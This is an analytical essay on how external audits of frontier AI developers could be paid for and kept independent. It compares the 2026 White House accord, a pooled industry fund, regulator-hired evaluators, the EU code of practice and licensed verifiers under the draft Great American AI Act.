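A developer that has promised to use an outside auditor can't give all the work to its own staff. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, made that promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

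### The White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including in hacking, biology and chemistry. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also checks them. An independent board committee receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

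The accord had no dates until 3 December, when officials met the six companies, with SpaceX now listed instead of xAI. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies made a softer promise about the board committee, which they "will aim" to have meet by the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

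Oddly, these dates require a company to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to check. There is also no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31, and the committee could meet in January with no audit to read.

The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms similarly. A company that missed the deadline would face embarrassment but no fine. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

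The accord will probably increase the number of audits without adding another payer. Each company will hire its own auditor and still decide what that auditor can see. Six companies looking for auditors in the same four weeks might raise the prices charged by the few specialist teams. But a company that finds them too expensive can hire an accounting or security firm instead, since the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI may not need to buy anything new, because they could argue that the assessors already working inside them count as external evaluators.

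Some of the most vocal critics of these gaps sell audits themselves. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai points out that the accord doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. If one developer hired a firm that had helped design the controls under review, and another hired a demanding firm with no ties to it, both would have met their commitment. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent review of the auditors' work.

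Patrick Sullivan, of the audit firm A-LIGN, argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market also protects careful auditors from careless ones who charge less. Both firms would profit from rules that kept out cheaper rivals. But McLennan and Park's model supports Sullivan's point, because its auditors stay honest only if they earn enough to have something to lose. Desai's example, a firm reviewing its own design, would be a problem no matter who raised it.

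### What an audit could mean

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show how external audits differ. Without such levels, two companies could both report that they had passed an external audit, even if one auditor had spent three weeks sending questions to a model and the other had spent a year reading internal records. The group's cost estimates, which it calls very uncertain, are for one engagement at the first two levels and for a year at the others.

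| Level | Length | Evidence | Rough cost | Main safeguards for independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Tests of several versions of a model; the auditor mostly trusts the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Disclosure of conflicts |
| 2 (moderate) | Months or more | Internal documents, interviews, repeats of some of the company's tests | $1 million or more | Accreditation, cooling-off periods, varied income |
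| 3 (high) | Several years | Full access and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars | Somebody other than the developer pays |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Checks on hardware and records that could expose deliberate deception | Several million dollars | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A level 1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That auditor couldn't rule out a second, undisclosed model, but a level 3 auditor probably could, by accounting for the company's computing power.

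Based on these figures, the accord might bring evaluators a total of $1.8 million to $3.6 million for one limited audit of each of the six companies, or at least $6 million for six moderate audits. METR alone spent $8.2 million in 2024. A yearly audit of each company would help a few evaluators, but it wouldn't support a large new industry.

The level 2 requirement for varied income is hard to meet. In other industries, a client usually threatens an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor whose only clients are six developers would fail either test, because at least one must provide about 16.7% or more of its fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting a higher limit for AI or having evaluators find other customers.

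The levels prohibit a developer from paying its own examiner only at level 3. That level did not yet exist in January 2026, but Brundage and colleagues thought it might be feasible in early 2027 with enough investment. They wanted progress on other ways of paying by the end of 2026 but recommended none in particular because there was so little evidence about which would work.

### A pooled industry fund

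*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and decide which evaluators and methods qualify. The fund would assign evaluators to a different developer after a set period. The proposal leaves open who would read the reports.

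Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spends $19 billion would contribute $9.5 million, enough for at least 15 limited audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues suggest. A company that spends $100 billion would contribute $50 million. The fund would therefore have far more than it needs to audit each company yearly, and could pay for tests that benefit the public but that no single developer would buy.

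An evaluator could criticise a developer without losing fees, because the developer wouldn't decide who got the next contract. But the developer would still decide whether to give the evaluator access. Koivula and Tlaie suggest encrypted analysis and secure testing environments, which would reassure a company worried about leaks but wouldn't help if the company refused access. The fund's members could agree in advance to admit any evaluator it sent, but unless a law enforced that agreement, a company could leave the fund after an unfavourable report.

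Developers might also influence the fund together. Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to provide the initial funding and recruit the founding members. If all the members disliked a subject, such as outside reviews of safety culture, they could press the fund to leave it off the list. An evaluator working on that subject, which now has six possible clients, would then have no other client to approach.

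The proposal is inspired by Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. After a boiler exploded in a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. AI companies have less reason than those entrepreneurs to set up a strict fund voluntarily, because an exploding boiler destroys its owner's building, while an engineered epidemic would mostly kill strangers.

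If contributions were linked to capital spending, the fund would grow with the industry. It would also shrink when AI investment fell, which is when evaluators' investors and donors would be likely to cut back too. The fund could protect evaluators by building up reserves in good years.

Insurers could pay for evaluations instead. Brundage and colleagues favour studying this option because an insurer loses money if an evaluator underestimates a risk. But insurers care only about losses they must cover. If a policy pays out at most $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurers will struggle with risks that could hit the whole world at once, and that developers need clear legal liability before insurance gives them much reason to be careful.

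### Evaluators hired by a regulator

A regulator can also hire evaluators itself, as the European AI Office did through its tender for technical help. Taxpayers provide the money, and the regulator chooses the evaluator, sets the scope and receives the report. The developer can't replace the evaluator or offer it a better contract next year.

Access then depends on the regulator's powers. America's CAISI can hire any company, but it tests unreleased models only with developers' consent. The European Commission has more power. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and request access for them. It can also fine a developer that doesn't provide access.

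The evaluator still depends on an official, who may have political reasons to want a report to attract little attention or a lot of it. With $10 million a year, CAISI could pay for ten moderate audits but would then have nothing left for its own staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a regulator could run a pool funded by developers. Contributions would be compulsory, and the regulator would control who gets the work.

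The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also leaves developers to hire their evaluators. It requires companies that sign it to undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model goes on sale. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following the code complies with the AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, many developers had signed by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

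The code probably strengthens evaluators' bargaining position, because signatories can't rely only on their own staff. But they have to use outside evaluators only to the extent that they can find qualified ones. A developer could avoid this duty by offering so little money or time that nobody accepts, then claiming that nobody was available. The AI Office could guard against this by asking for evidence of what the developer had offered.

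### Licensed private verifiers

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), is the most detailed American proposal. It would require every large frontier developer to hire a private "independent verification organization" licensed by the director of CAISI. A developer counts as large if it has more than $500 million in yearly revenue and has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The first audit would be due within a year of the law's passage, with others every six months after that.

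The developer would choose the verifier and presumably negotiate and pay the fee, since the draft has no rule about it. The draft would set much of the scope, requiring the verifier to consider weapons, cyberattacks and other crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape control. It would not require the verifier to consider harmful manipulation or discrimination. The verifier would judge both whether the developer had followed its own policies and whether its precautions were good enough.

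The draft would require more access than the accord or an industry fund. A developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request, subject to narrow security rules, and the verifier would have to report any important limit on its work. A developer that refused could be fined up to $1 million a day. At that rate, a year of refusal would cost $365 million, which is 73% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million but less than 1% for one with $50 billion. A court could also order the largest companies to comply, which might worry them more than the fine.

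CAISI's director would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier lost its independence, departed seriously from its approved methods or vouched for models whose risks turned out to be unacceptable. This changes the simple model of concealment described earlier. If one client provides a share s of a firm's quasi-rents, an honest report costs the firm s. Hiding the finding has an expected cost of x, the chance of exposure, because a firm that lost its licence would lose all its quasi-rents. Hiding it is therefore profitable only if x is less than s. For a client that provides 60%, hiding the finding was profitable in the earlier model even if exposure was certain. With the licence at stake, it is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 60%.

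The threat works only if the director is willing to carry it out. If one of three licensed verifiers lost its licence, the six developers would have only two to choose from, so the director might prefer to overlook a mistake. The director could also order extra audits to reproduce a verifier's findings, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, which would make mistakes more likely to be exposed.

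Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone could prove wilful misconduct. This would remove a cost that could bankrupt a small firm. But Reynolds and Francis thought fear of lawsuits helped keep accountants strict with their most important clients, and verifiers would mostly lose that fear. Brundage and colleagues prefer narrower protection, for auditors who can show they followed good practice.

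The public, including customers and researchers, might learn little from the audits. Reports would go to CAISI's director and to state attorneys general who asked for them, but they would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the section on audits doesn't require anyone to publish them. Publishing a summary of the findings, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, would protect most secrets and still let outsiders compare developers.

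The audit requirement would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Since the first audit might come a year after the law passed, a new firm could count on only about two years of work. It might therefore hesitate to hire specialists or build secure facilities. This is the hold-up problem again, with the risk being that Congress might not renew the requirement.

The draft Great American AI Act may never become law. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) presented it on 4 June as a text for comment before formal introduction. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) confirms that it had not yet been introduced. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

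ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers expect the draft to fail because parts of the industry and members of Congress object to it. The House Democrats' commission on AI considered it inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called the draft's plan to override state laws a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

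If Congress overrode the Illinois audit law with a federal requirement that expired after three years, developers could eventually face no audit requirement in the United States.

### How the arrangements compare

Most entries in this table are predictions. The accord's first deadlines haven't passed, the fund and the licences don't exist, and nobody has done a level 3 audit yet.

| Arrangement | Prices | Scope | Independence | Survival of evaluators | Control of access |
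|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | May rise briefly | Developer decides the details | Developer chooses and pays | Some extra work, with no guarantee that it continues | Developer |
| Industry fund | Fund sets them | Fund decides, perhaps under members' influence | No direct payment from the developer tested | Steadier income that falls with AI investment | Developer, unless members agree otherwise |
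| Evaluators hired by a regulator | Public tender sets them | Regulator decides | Free of developers, dependent on the regulator | Depends on budgets and length of contracts | Regulator if it has legal powers, otherwise the developer |
| EU code of practice | Should rise, unless developers use the exception | Developer negotiates the details | Developer chooses the evaluator | More demand from companies that sign | Developer |
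| Licensed verifiers in the House draft | Higher while few firms have licences | Law lists the main risks | Developer chooses; the government can revoke the licence | Protection from lawsuits, but only about two years of assured work | Verifier has a legal right |
| Level 3 audit | Several million dollars a year | Auditor can examine anything relevant | Somebody else pays | Contracts last several years | Auditor, under a contract or law |

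No arrangement in the table fixes every problem. An industry fund changes who pays but leaves the developer in control of access. The House draft does roughly the reverse. A regulator with the EU's powers can change both, but its evaluators then depend on an agency that has enough money and is willing to spend it. A law could combine the House draft's right of access with a compulsory fund that assigns the verifiers. That would be closer to the reform in Gujarat, where auditors already had access to the plants.

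### Who has to prove what

Critics object that testing regimes put the burden of proof on the public. A developer may release its model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, and the people who would be harmed have neither the access nor the money to show this. For new drugs, though, the burden falls on the company.

Leicht makes the related complaint that evaluators publish worrying results, developers release the models anyway, and everyone gets used to it. If nothing terrible happens, opponents of regulation can point to those earlier warnings when a more serious one arrives. Leicht wants each evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation, from "don't release" to release without limits, though the evaluator need not be the one to make it.

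Auditors could shift some of the burden of proof to developers. Brundage and colleagues think that when a company withholds information without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do. Under the House draft, the verifier would assess whether the developer's precautions are adequate, so the developer couldn't rely on a lack of evidence that those precautions have failed. But a poor verdict wouldn't by itself block a release. The fines in that section apply to developers that fail to hire a verifier, obstruct it, break the reporting rules or don't keep records.

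If AISI is right that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, requiring such a certificate would amount to banning new frontier models. Some critics would welcome a ban, but the rest need a standard between proof of danger and proof of safety. The House draft's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, but verifiers have no settled way to measure either.

### Who gains from a mandate

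Evaluators profit from laws that force developers to buy evaluations. Leicht notes that many prominent evaluators share funders with the policy groups that campaign for such laws. Dan Hendrycks helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while involved with Gray Swan, which sells evaluations. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict of interest, but Leicht thinks the bill lost political support because of it.

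The same applies to some of the evidence for audits. Brundage's co-authors on *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, all of which could get more work or better access if developers followed the paper's advice. The listed authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in the paper. Tlaie, who proposed the industry fund, works at SaferAI, which does paid work for the AI Office.

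People who do a job are often the first to notice what is wrong with it, so the argument deserves consideration even though the people making it have an interest in it. But evidence from people who don't sell audits, such as the researchers in Gujarat, deserves more weight. Leicht proposes that evaluators become ordinary businesses and leave the campaigning to others, while governments or civil society groups with no stake in the industry decide which tests to order. This would keep evaluators' commercial interests out of the campaigning, but it would also push evaluators towards investors and commercial clients, who bring their own conflicts of interest.

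### Licences and small firms

Accreditation tends to favour large firms because much of its cost, like the cost of security, is the same whatever a firm's size. Large accounting firms also have other clients, so they could more easily stay under a 15% limit on income from any one developer.

The House draft would make this worse by requiring each licence applicant to have an adequate plan for every category of catastrophic risk on the list. A team that knows a lot about viruses but little about hacking couldn't qualify alone. It would have to work as a subcontractor to a bigger firm, which could bargain down its share of the fee.

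Brundage and colleagues propose reducing the problem by giving separate endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity, and by letting people without accreditation do limited technical work on a larger team. University researchers could take part this way. A public body could also pay part of the cost of a small firm's first licence. Some barrier is still useful, because a licence anyone could get would not stop the undercutting that Sullivan worries about.

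### One public payer

Replacing a few powerful buyers with a single fund or government agency may leave evaluators with only one buyer. Even a well-meaning fund has a reason to push prices down. With $30 million it can buy 50 audits at $600,000 each or 100 at $300,000, and 100 audits look better in its annual report. Evaluators who lost money at the lower price would have no other buyer.

A public fund could avoid this bargaining by fixing the fee in advance, like the researchers in Gujarat. It could set the fee at audited costs plus a margin and sign contracts for several years. It could also separate the people who set the fee from those who judge how many audits the fund has bought.

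Political control of evaluations is harder to fix by setting better prices. A government could cut an evaluator's budget after an unwelcome report, or drop a subject it didn't want to discuss. If Washington, Brussels and London had separate funds, the evaluator could apply elsewhere. The funds would be much more useful if each government also had a legal right to send the evaluator into AI companies.
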